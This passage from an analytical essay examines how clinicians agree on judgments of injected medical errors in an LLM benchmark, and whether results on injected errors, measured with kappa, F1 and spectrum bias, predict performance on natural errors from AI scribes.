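4. A program checked the size of the edit. A dosage error could remove at most six tokens and add at most six. Fabricated evidence could make the answer up to two sentences longer.
5. A language model checked that the intended error was there, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or management, and that the text read smoothly. The injecting model got a second attempt if the edit failed either check, and the team discarded edits that failed again.

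For the clinical review, the team took three pairs for each combination of error type and injecting model, giving 117 pairs (13 × 3 × 3), all in English. The 12 reviewers saw the original and edited answers with the changed passage highlighted. They answered yes or no to one question, "Could it change the diagnosis or management of the patient?", and could add a reason. Eleven reviewers judged 20 pairs each and one judged 14, so every pair had two verdicts.

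The reviewers said yes in 188 of 234 reviews, or 80.3% (95% interval 75.2% to 85.5%). In the fifth step, a language model had already used nearly the same question to remove edits it classified as unimportant. So 80.3% is how often clinicians agreed with the model about the edits it kept, and the share of all injected errors that matter is probably lower.

Taking equal numbers of each type makes little difference. Weighting each type's rate by its share of the 1,921 pairs in the main HealthBench analysis gives an average of 79%.

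### Agreement close to chance

The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 81 of the 117 pairs (69.2%). Since they gave 188 yes verdicts in total, both must have said yes to 76 pairs and no to 5, and they disagreed on the other 36.

| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Expected if the two verdicts were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 76 | 75.5 |
| One yes, one no | 36 | 37.0 |
| Both no | 5 | 4.5 |

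The observed and expected counts are almost identical. Fleiss' kappa is the suitable coefficient because the reviewers changed from pair to pair. Chance agreement is 0.803² + 0.197² = 0.684, so kappa is (0.692 − 0.684) / (1 − 0.684) = 0.03. Farrow and colleagues do not report this pooled value, but it follows from their published rates.

A kappa of 0.03 means that one reviewer's verdict on an edit is almost no help in predicting the other's. It doesn't mean that the reviewers were guessing or that the errors are harmless. The filters had removed most of the edits that looked unimportant, so the remaining edits differed little in apparent importance. A review can confirm that clinicians consider most of the edits important even if its kappa is 0.

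The reviewers' agreement can't reliably show which edits to drop. If the team kept only the edits that both reviewers considered important, 65% would remain, compared with 96% if it kept those that at least one considered important.

The sample also had no harmless edits for comparison, such as replacing "paracetamol" with "acetaminophen", another name for the same drug. Reviewers may have said yes partly because a highlighted change in a study of errors looks important. The 80.3% would be convincing if they had said yes to 10% of harmless edits, but much less so if they had said yes to 60%.

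### The case for raw agreement

Farrow and colleagues prefer raw agreement to kappa, partly because Cohen's kappa requires a fixed pair of raters, which this review did not have. The team randomly chose which reviewer was "A" and which was "B" for each item, and repeated this 200 times. Across the repetitions, kappa for several error types switched between positive and negative.

The published rates show how Cohen's kappa can depend on who is labelled "A" and who is labelled "B". For fabricated evidence, one pair of answers got two yeses, one got two noes and seven got one of each. If "A" gave the yes in all seven splits, Cohen's kappa would be 0.03. If "A" gave four and "B" gave three, it would be −0.54. The objection to Cohen's kappa is therefore right, but Fleiss' kappa doesn't have this problem, as the team acknowledges.

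Their second reason is that Fleiss' kappa is unstable when most verdicts are yes. They calculated it for nine error types they describe as directly wrong, such as a wrong dose or a contraindicated drug. They say the edits in the other four types (fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnosis and over-triage, meaning too much urgency) modify or extend a claim without contradicting it.

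| Error types | Pairs | Yes verdicts | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 117 | 80.3% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 0.03 (calculated from published rates) |
| Nine "directly wrong" types | 81 | 87.0% | 84.0% | 77.4% | 0.29 (published) |
| Other four | 36 | 65.3% | 36.1% | 54.7% | −0.41 (calculated from published rates) |

For the nine types, the 95% interval is −0.01 to 0.57 for kappa and 75.3% to 91.4% for raw agreement. Kappa is less precise here, but both intervals include the level of agreement expected by chance. Two people who said yes to a random 87% of edits without reading them would agree 77% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0. Raw agreement looks more reassuring only because it isn't compared with chance, and it would be a stable 100% if every reviewer always said yes.

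The team could have reported both the 84% and the kappa, and explained that the kappa was low partly because the filters had worked. The 84% alone may suggest that the reviewers were good at telling important edits from unimportant ones, but the data barely support that.

Agreement also differed between the injecting models, at 76.9% for Qwen's edits, 71.8% for DeepSeek's and 59.0% for Gemini's. The figure for Gemini's edits was below the 67% expected by chance. With 39 pairs per model, the differences between models could easily be random variation, but agreement was lowest for the edits used in the study's main results.

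### Was the grouping fixed beforehand?

The rise from 69.2% to 84.0% depends on excluding four error types. Farrow and colleagues say they grouped the types by how the edit works, but they don't say when. The four excluded types had the lowest agreement, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the team had chosen them before seeing the results.

Over-triage also fits the description poorly. The paper's example sends someone with a tension headache to the emergency services, which is as direct an instruction as telling someone with chest pain to wait.

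The pipeline sorts the 13 types into five families, and each of the four contentious types comes from a different family. The next table shows agreement by family, recalculated from the published rates for each type.

| Family | Error types | Pairs | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Dosage, threshold, treatment, fabricated evidence | 36 | 77.8% | 0.07 |
| Contextual | Missed contraindication, wrong diagnosis, additional diagnosis | 27 | 70.4% | 0.02 |
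| Urgency | Under-triage, over-triage | 18 | 72.2% | −0.16 |
| Omission | Failure to seek information, missing step | 18 | 72.2% | 0.26 |
| Calibration | Overconfidence, overgeneralisation | 18 | 44.4% | −0.25 |

No family reaches the 0.29 of the nine types, and with so few pairs none of these kappas is precise.

Choosing groups after seeing the results exaggerates the differences between them. If all 13 types had the same underlying agreement of 69%, with nine pairs per type, the four lowest would still average about 53% and the other nine about 77% by chance. The actual gap, 36% against 84%, is wider, so the types probably do differ, though by less than the published comparison suggests.

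Farrow and colleagues offer another plausible explanation. They argue that invented evidence and false confidence change how much someone trusts a decision but not necessarily the decision itself, so a question about management captures them poorly. To test this, the team could define the two groups now and then have clinicians review new pairs.

The kappa of −0.41 is harder to explain. The reviewers split on 23 of the 36 pairs, compared with about 16 expected by chance. Some reviewers may think that an invented study always matters, and others that it never does. If many pairs happened to combine one reviewer of each kind, they would disagree more often than chance predicts. The negative kappa could also be an effect of picking out the error types with the lowest agreement.

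### Wrong doses and invented studies

Agreement was highest, at 100%, for dosage errors and two other error types, and lowest for fabricated evidence. All 18 verdicts on dosage errors were yes. For fabricated evidence, nine of 18 verdicts were yes, and the reviewers agreed on two of nine pairs (22.2%). With only nine pairs for each of these two types, the 95% intervals are wide, about 66% to 100% for dosage errors and 3% to 60% for fabricated evidence, but they don't overlap.

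Clinicians' agreement on injected errors does not show that they recognise wrong doses reliably and invented studies badly. In one pair, about hair transplants, the injecting model had attached an invented registry study of more than 15,000 cases to a graft-survival figure that the answer already gave correctly. A physiotherapist said no, because the answer set out the risks and benefits well enough without the study. A doctor said yes, because patients might be more likely to consent to a treatment "founded on invented clinical evidence".

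Both clinicians accepted that the study was invented, but they disagreed about what a patient would do after reading about it. If the question had been whether the passage contained an error, they would probably have agreed. But a highlight had shown them where to look, and without it they would have had to search for the study to find out that it didn't exist.

Dosage errors can be easy to miss, even though their consequences are easy to judge. The median o3 answer was 492 tokens long, and a dosage edit could replace at most six of them. Because the edit was highlighted, the reviewers did not have to search for it, which is usually the hard part of checking a long answer.

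### Would clinicians find the errors themselves?

MEDEC gives some idea of how much harder the search is. Ben Abacha and colleagues gave two doctors texts from the test set without marking the errors, and asked them to decide whether each text contained an error and, if so, identify the sentence. About half of the texts contained an error, so always answering "error" would be right about half the time. One doctor was right on 80% of texts and the other on 72%. Their accuracy fell to 66% and 67% respectively when they also had to identify the right sentence.

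In texts with a drug error, the category closest to dosage errors, one doctor found the sentence containing it 72% of the time and the other 76%. If their misses were unrelated, both would find 55% of the drug errors, only one would find 39%, and both would miss 7%. Clinicians could therefore agree 100% of the time that these errors are important and still disagree about more than a third of them when they have to find them.

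The comparison is rough, because MEDEC uses different texts and most of its drug errors are probably wrong choices of drug, not wrong doses. The doctors also had an easier task than most raters, because each text was short and contained at most one injected error.

The review by Farrow and colleagues doesn't test classification. In one pair, the injecting model changed the suggested pain relief for a child with an ear infection from "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" to "aspirin". Both reviewers said yes. A medical student named Reye's syndrome, a rare, dangerous illness linked to aspirin in children, while a physiotherapist wrote only that aspirin could harm the child in some cases. The team had injected the error as a missed contraindication, but a clinician choosing from the 13 types could reasonably have called it a treatment error. The reviewers' agreement doesn't show how often they would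 have picked the same label.

The reviewers also did not have to decide whether the new statement was false, and a correct change can affect treatment too. One of the taxonomy's examples of a threshold error raises a blood-pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85. That could change management, but British guidance uses 135/85 as a target for many patients who measure their blood pressure at home, so a reviewer could answer yes without thinking the edit is wrong.

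Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that no one established that the original answers were free of errors. In a separate test on 380 pairs, they had a program break answers into claims and search the web for supporting evidence. It flagged unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers, although it is unclear how many of those claims were real errors. Errors in the originals matter a lot if a team treats the originals as correct when scoring an automatic judge, but less if it only compares the two versions of an answer, since both contain those errors.

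A team could answer more of these questions with a similar set of pairs, including some with harmless edits, by changing the order of the reviewers' work. Each reviewer would first see only the original or the altered version of an answer, with nothing highlighted, and would mark any errors and categorise each one. The team would then reveal the edit and ask whether the new statement is wrong and whether it could change the patient's care. The team could then calculate agreement separately for finding errors, classifying them and judging their importance. Any errors that reviewers marked in the originals would show how free of errors those answers were.

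## Whether results on injected errors carry over to natural errors

Suppose two clinicians check notes in which half the sentences contain an injected error. Each finds 90% of the errors and wrongly marks 2% of the correct sentences. Their kappa is 0.78, and 98% of the sentences each clinician marks do contain an error. A hospital would want to know how the same clinicians would do on ordinary notes from an AI scribe, where perhaps one sentence in 50 contains an error and the errors may be harder to spot.

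The formula that links kappa to prevalence gives the answer for each combination, as long as the clinicians still wrongly mark 2% of the correct sentences as errors.

| Sentences with an error | Errors each clinician finds | Kappa | One clinician's error labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.78 | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 96% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.42 | 48% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.16 | 34% |

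The rarity of errors alone lowers kappa from 0.78 to 0.42. If the clinicians also find only half of the natural errors, kappa falls to 0.16. A team can correct for rarity using only the formula and a rough estimate of how common errors are, but it has to test the clinicians on natural errors to learn how many they would miss.

### Balanced test sets

Automatic judges have the same problem, and F1, the score usually used to evaluate them, can hide it. If half the notes in a test contain an error, a program that flags every note has an F1 of 0.67.

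Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 language models on injected errors in English, Chinese and Japanese notes. Each altered note had a correct version that differed in one sentence. The models judged every note separately, and a pair counted as a success only if the model flagged the altered note and did not flag the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would succeed on 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, although many had F1 scores above 0.6.

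For example, the model Gemma 3-4B flagged, on average, 94.2% of the altered notes and 92.8% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Those rates give an F1 of 0.66 when half the notes contain errors, but would give an F1 of 0.04 if only 2% did.

A model can succeed on fewer than 25% of pairs and still have some ability to tell the notes apart, because a strong preference for one answer also lowers the success rate. For example, a program that flags a random 90% of notes would succeed on only 9% of pairs. Llama 3.1-70B succeeded on 20.0% of pairs, but it distinguished weakly between the notes, flagging 64% of the altered ones and 49% of the correct ones.

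All 15 models are fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and well behind the best systems of 2026. Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini on one English set, where it succeeded on 42.3% of pairs with an F1 of 0.66. Gemma 3-4B succeeded on 5.5% of the same pairs with nearly the same F1, so a team comparing the two models by F1 would have seen almost no difference.

### Conspicuous errors and spectrum bias

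Farrow and colleagues illustrate a dosage error with advice to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache. Fox and colleagues found a natural error with the same drug in their census of commercial scribes. The doctor had told the patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day, but the note gave the dose as 500 mg up to four times a day. A clinician can question the first dose without reading anything else. The second looks like an ordinary prescription, so only someone who checks the conversation will notice that it is half what the doctor said.

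Medical researchers know this problem from diagnostic tests, where it is called spectrum bias. A test can look excellent when researchers compare very ill patients with healthy people, then disappoint when doctors use it on patients with early disease or with other conditions that resemble it. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein examined why many tests had looked promising at first and later proved of little use. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for bowel cancer.

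In 1999, Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by comparing published studies of many tests. Studies that recruited people known to have the disease and a separate control group reported a diagnostic odds ratio about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease, divided by the odds in people without it. For a test that is correct for 80% of people in each group, the ratio is 16. Tripling it to 48 would make the test appear correct for about 87% of each group.

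Injected errors can be like the very ill patients in a study of a diagnostic test, and carefully cleaned sentences like the healthy controls. Ordinary notes are full of sentences that look like errors, such as reasonable inferences and rounded numbers, and a benchmark that removes ambiguous cases will have fewer of them. If 2% of sentences contained errors and each of the two clinicians found 90% of them, kappa would fall from 0.42 to 0.23 when the share of sound sentences each clinician wrongly marked rose from 2% to 5%. Only 27% of one clinician's error labels would then be right, a smaller share than if the clinician had missed half of the errors but wrongly marked only 2% of sound sentences.

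Results can differ even between two sets of injected errors. In their study of automatic judges, Fox and colleagues measured how often one judge gave an altered note a lower score than its correct version, where guessing would give 0.5. The rate was 0.939 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors in MEDEC, the benchmark based mostly on exam questions. Neither figure measures the judge's performance on natural errors, but the gap shows that accuracy on injected errors depends on who injected them and how.

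### Differences in style

A trained detector can also succeed by learning how injected errors are written. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on several sets of answers to questions about a supplied text. In one set, HaluEval, researchers prompted a model to write the wrong answers and took the correct ones from an existing collection of questions. In two others, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, models produced the hallucinations while answering normally, and people labelled them.

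A detector trained on labelled examples had an F1 of 99.6% on the prompted hallucinations, 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. But the datasets also differ in other ways:

- Half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinated, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+. The published accuracy figures imply only about 18% in the part of RAGTruth used for testing.
- The median supplied text is 321 characters long in HaluEval, about 1,200 in RAGTruth and 2,800 in TRIVIA+.
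- HaluEval has 20,000 examples, against 989 and 3,224, so the detector had far more to learn from.

Prevalence is the easiest difference to correct for. The published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to calculate how often each detector flagged sound answers, and then what its F1 would have been if half of the answers were hallucinated.

| | Prompted (HaluEval) | Natural (RAGTruth) | Natural (TRIVIA+) |
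|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, published F1 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Trained detector, adjusted to a balanced set | 99.6% | 78% | 75% |
| Untrained judge, published F1 | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| Untrained judge, adjusted to a balanced set | 82.5% | 83% | 78% |

The untrained judge was a general language model with a carefully written prompt. After the adjustment, it did about as well on the natural hallucinations in RAGTruth as on the prompted ones, so its apparent drop of 21 points came entirely from the difference in prevalence. The trained detector's score still drops by more than 20 points after the adjustment, probably because it learned to rely on features of the prompted answers that a reader wouldn't use, such as the style of the model that wrote them. When Chen and colleagues mapped the answers by their language, prompted hallucinations formed a visibly separate group,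 while natural ones were mixed in with the sound answers.

Text length accounts for some of the remaining gap but probably not most of it. On TRIVIA+, the trained detector's F1 was 50.4% for supplied texts of more than 5,000 characters and 72.5% for those under 1,000. Even the higher score is far below 99.6%.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate detector for each dataset. Their results show that prompted hallucinations are easier to learn to detect, but don't show how well a detector trained on them would work on natural ones. Such a detector could do much worse than 67%, because natural hallucinations would lack the style it had learned.

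Medical benchmarks can contain similar giveaways. MedHallu, which Farrow and colleagues used in their first experiment, pairs correct and hallucinated answers to medical questions. The correct answers come from the conclusions of research abstracts, so some refer to a study that the reader can't see, while a model writing a false answer has no such study to mention. If 85% of the hallucinated answers but only half of the correct ones made sense on their own, a program that flagged every answer that did would have an F1 of 0.72 on a balanced set, without any medical knowledge. If only 2% of the answers were hallucinated, 97% of its flags would be wrong.

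### Less certain labels

Mistakes in the reference labels may also lower the score on natural errors, because people have to find these errors and agree on them, whereas the person who injects an error knows where it is.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 800 answers from 400 real conversations between people and chatbots in 2023. The conversations are not specifically clinical. They found hallucinations in 251 answers (31.4%). The best of six language models had an F1 of 63.9% when judging each answer by itself, far below 99.6%.

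But the annotators did not agree closely either. Three of them labelled the first 400 answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.591. At a prevalence of 31.4%, that corresponds to an F1 of about 72% between two annotators. The best model's F1 was about 64%, so it was only about eight points below the agreement between two people. One annotator labelled the other 400 answers alone, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have disagreed.

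The set includes no injected errors for comparison, and its "authentic" data are also filtered. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and removed topics such as stories and computer code because the answers are hard to judge objectively.

The definition of an error can matter even more than the annotators' mistakes. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of their scribe notes under different standards, the share of notes with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%. Reviewers need such a standard to decide what counts as a natural error, whereas an injected error is labelled before anyone reads it.

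### Errors nobody thought to inject

The scribe census is the most detailed example here of natural clinical errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed error in 177 of the 565 notes from their 142 consultations, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The three scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied names and dates. If invented identities and dates are excluded from the count, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

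Invented names and sexes were the second-largest group of errors. One scribe could not make out a patient's name and called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Mistaken identity is not among the five error types in MEDEC or the 13 in the benchmark by Farrow and colleagues, so a judge could get a perfect score on both benchmarks without ever detecting a case of it.

Another group of errors did not fit any published category. In one consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Notes from two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as fitted. An error like this is easy to write once someone has seen it, but a team that starts with a list of medical mistakes would be unlikely to think of it.

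The researchers wrote 30 consultations containing details that scribes tend to mishandle. Of the notes from these consultations, 18.3% contained a confirmed error, compared with 43.4% of the notes from recorded UK consultations in which real clinicians saw actors playing patients. This also hints that errors are hard to anticipate, although the written consultations used synthetic speech, and clearer audio may explain part of the difference.

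Natural errors also cluster, whereas benchmarks usually inject one error per text. All 18 findings in which a scribe assigned an illness to the wrong relative came from a single consultation, and all 53 findings of a dropped diagnosis came from one product. A clinician who spots one wrong relative will probably check the others, so recall may be higher for clustered errors than for scattered ones. Clustering also means that 18 errors from one consultation give much less information than 18 from different consultations.

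### Clinical studies with both kinds of error

Few clinical studies compare results on injected and natural errors directly. The two that come closest tested software, and neither measured whether clinicians' agreement on injected errors carries over to natural ones.

*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) compared hallucination detectors on two sets of summaries of patient-clinician conversations. For one set, the researchers created hallucinations by removing facts from the conversations but leaving them in the summaries. For example, if a penicillin allergy is deleted from the transcript, a summary that still mentions it is no longer supported. The other set contained hallucinations that models produced while summarising.

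A detector's results on injected errors did not reliably predict its results on natural hallucinations. But results did carry over well for detectors that use a language model to check individual facts.

The two sets are also labelled differently. In the injected set, removing a fact determines whether the summary is supported. According to *MedHal* (2025), clinical experts had to sort statements in the natural set into hallucinations, inferences, misunderstandings and statements without factual errors. To test detectors trained on synthetic data, *MedHal* uses those summaries and hospital notes in which medical students had planted errors.

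Fox and colleagues tested two methods for finding omissions, first on notes from which they had deleted one fact and then on 261 notes from the scribe census. One method lists the facts in the transcript and checks each against the note. The other does the same work in a single prompt. The census's panel of AI models had confirmed an omission in 87 of the scribe notes and cleared the other 174.

| | Fact-by-fact method | Single prompt |
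|---|---|---|
| Notes with a deleted fact that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Scribe notes with a confirmed omission that it flagged | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Cleared scribe notes that it flagged | 22.4% | 44.2% |

Both methods found more omissions in the scribe notes than in the constructed ones, because a real note leaves things out in many places and each omission gives the method another chance to flag the note. False alarms rose even more steeply. In the census, 15.4% of notes had a confirmed omission. At that prevalence, a hospital would expect 62% of the fact-by-fact method's flags to be right based on the results on deleted facts, but about 30% based on the results on scribe notes.

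After the researchers chose a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the cleared ones. This is close to its original results, so the methods had not necessarily become worse at telling notes apart. The researchers chose the threshold on the same notes, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new ones. Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the panel had missed or considered too minor.

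A method can flag the right note for the wrong reason. The fact-by-fact method flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those it named the fact that the panel had found missing. Fox and colleagues matched the facts by their wording, so 34 is approximate. In a benchmark with one deleted fact per note, nobody would expect a second real omission that could make a mistaken flag look correct.

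### What injected errors are still good for

Injected errors can be hard to detect. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, the first raters all missed the expected injected error in 35 sections. In an earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. Natural errors can be obvious, as when one scribe in the census recorded a patient's temperature as 13.7°C.

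The total number of injected errors is known, so recall can be calculated. Two clinicians who together find 48 of 60 injected errors have found 80%. If they find 94 natural errors, their recall is unknown because the total could be 100 or 200. For errors that almost everyone overlooks, injection is often the only way to measure recall, because natural examples never get into the reference labels.

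Results on natural errors may not carry over from one product to another either. The dropped diagnoses in the census all came from one product, so testing a judge only on another product's notes would not have shown whether it could catch them. Scribes also change with each new version, whereas a team can inject the same errors into notes from any product. A low score on injected errors is also informative, because clinicians who miss half of a set of obvious wrong doses are unlikely to do better on subtle ones.

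### A test that mixes both

A team can measure how well results carry over by putting both kinds of error in front of the same clinicians:

1. Draw a random sample of ordinary notes from the scribe the team wants to evaluate, without selecting those that look suspicious.
2. Have other people label a small pilot set, and base the types of injected error on the natural errors they find.
3. Inject errors into a random part of the sample, and make harmless edits in other notes, so that an edited style does not give the errors away.
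4. Ask the clinicians to label every note independently. Nothing in the notes marks the edits, and the clinicians don't know how many there are.
5. Have an adjudicator review all the marks together, without knowing which errors are injected.
6. Publish the number of injected errors, the prevalence with and without them, and the results for each kind of error separately.

For example, 300 notes of 29 sentences each contain 8,700 sentences. At the rate Asgari and colleagues reported, about 128 of them would contain a natural hallucination. Injecting one error into each of 60 notes would raise the prevalence from about 1.5% to 2.2%, so errors would still be rare. Suppose clinicians A and B then produce these results.

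| | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 | Unknown |
| Found by A | 48 | 70 |
| Found by B | 45 | 64 |
| Found by both | 39 | 40 |
| Share of A's errors that B also found | 81% | 57% |
| Total estimated from the overlap | 55 | 112 |

The clinicians' recall for natural errors is unknown, but the team can calculate the figure in the fifth row the same way for both kinds of error, so it allows a fair comparison. B found 81% of A's injected errors and 57% of A's natural ones. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 40 if the errors are independent, so in this example the result on injected errors would not carry over.

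The injected errors also allow a check on capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between those found by two raters. It estimates 55 injected errors when there were 60, so it is 8% too low. Its estimate of 112 natural errors is probably too low as well, perhaps by more, since natural errors may vary more in how easy they are to spot.

A single kappa for all the notes would hide the difference between injected and natural errors, and it would change if the team injected 200 errors instead of 60. To test an automatic judge as well, the team can set the judge's threshold on half of the notes without injected errors. It can then report recall, precision and false alarms on the other half, alongside the judge's recall on the injected errors at the same threshold.
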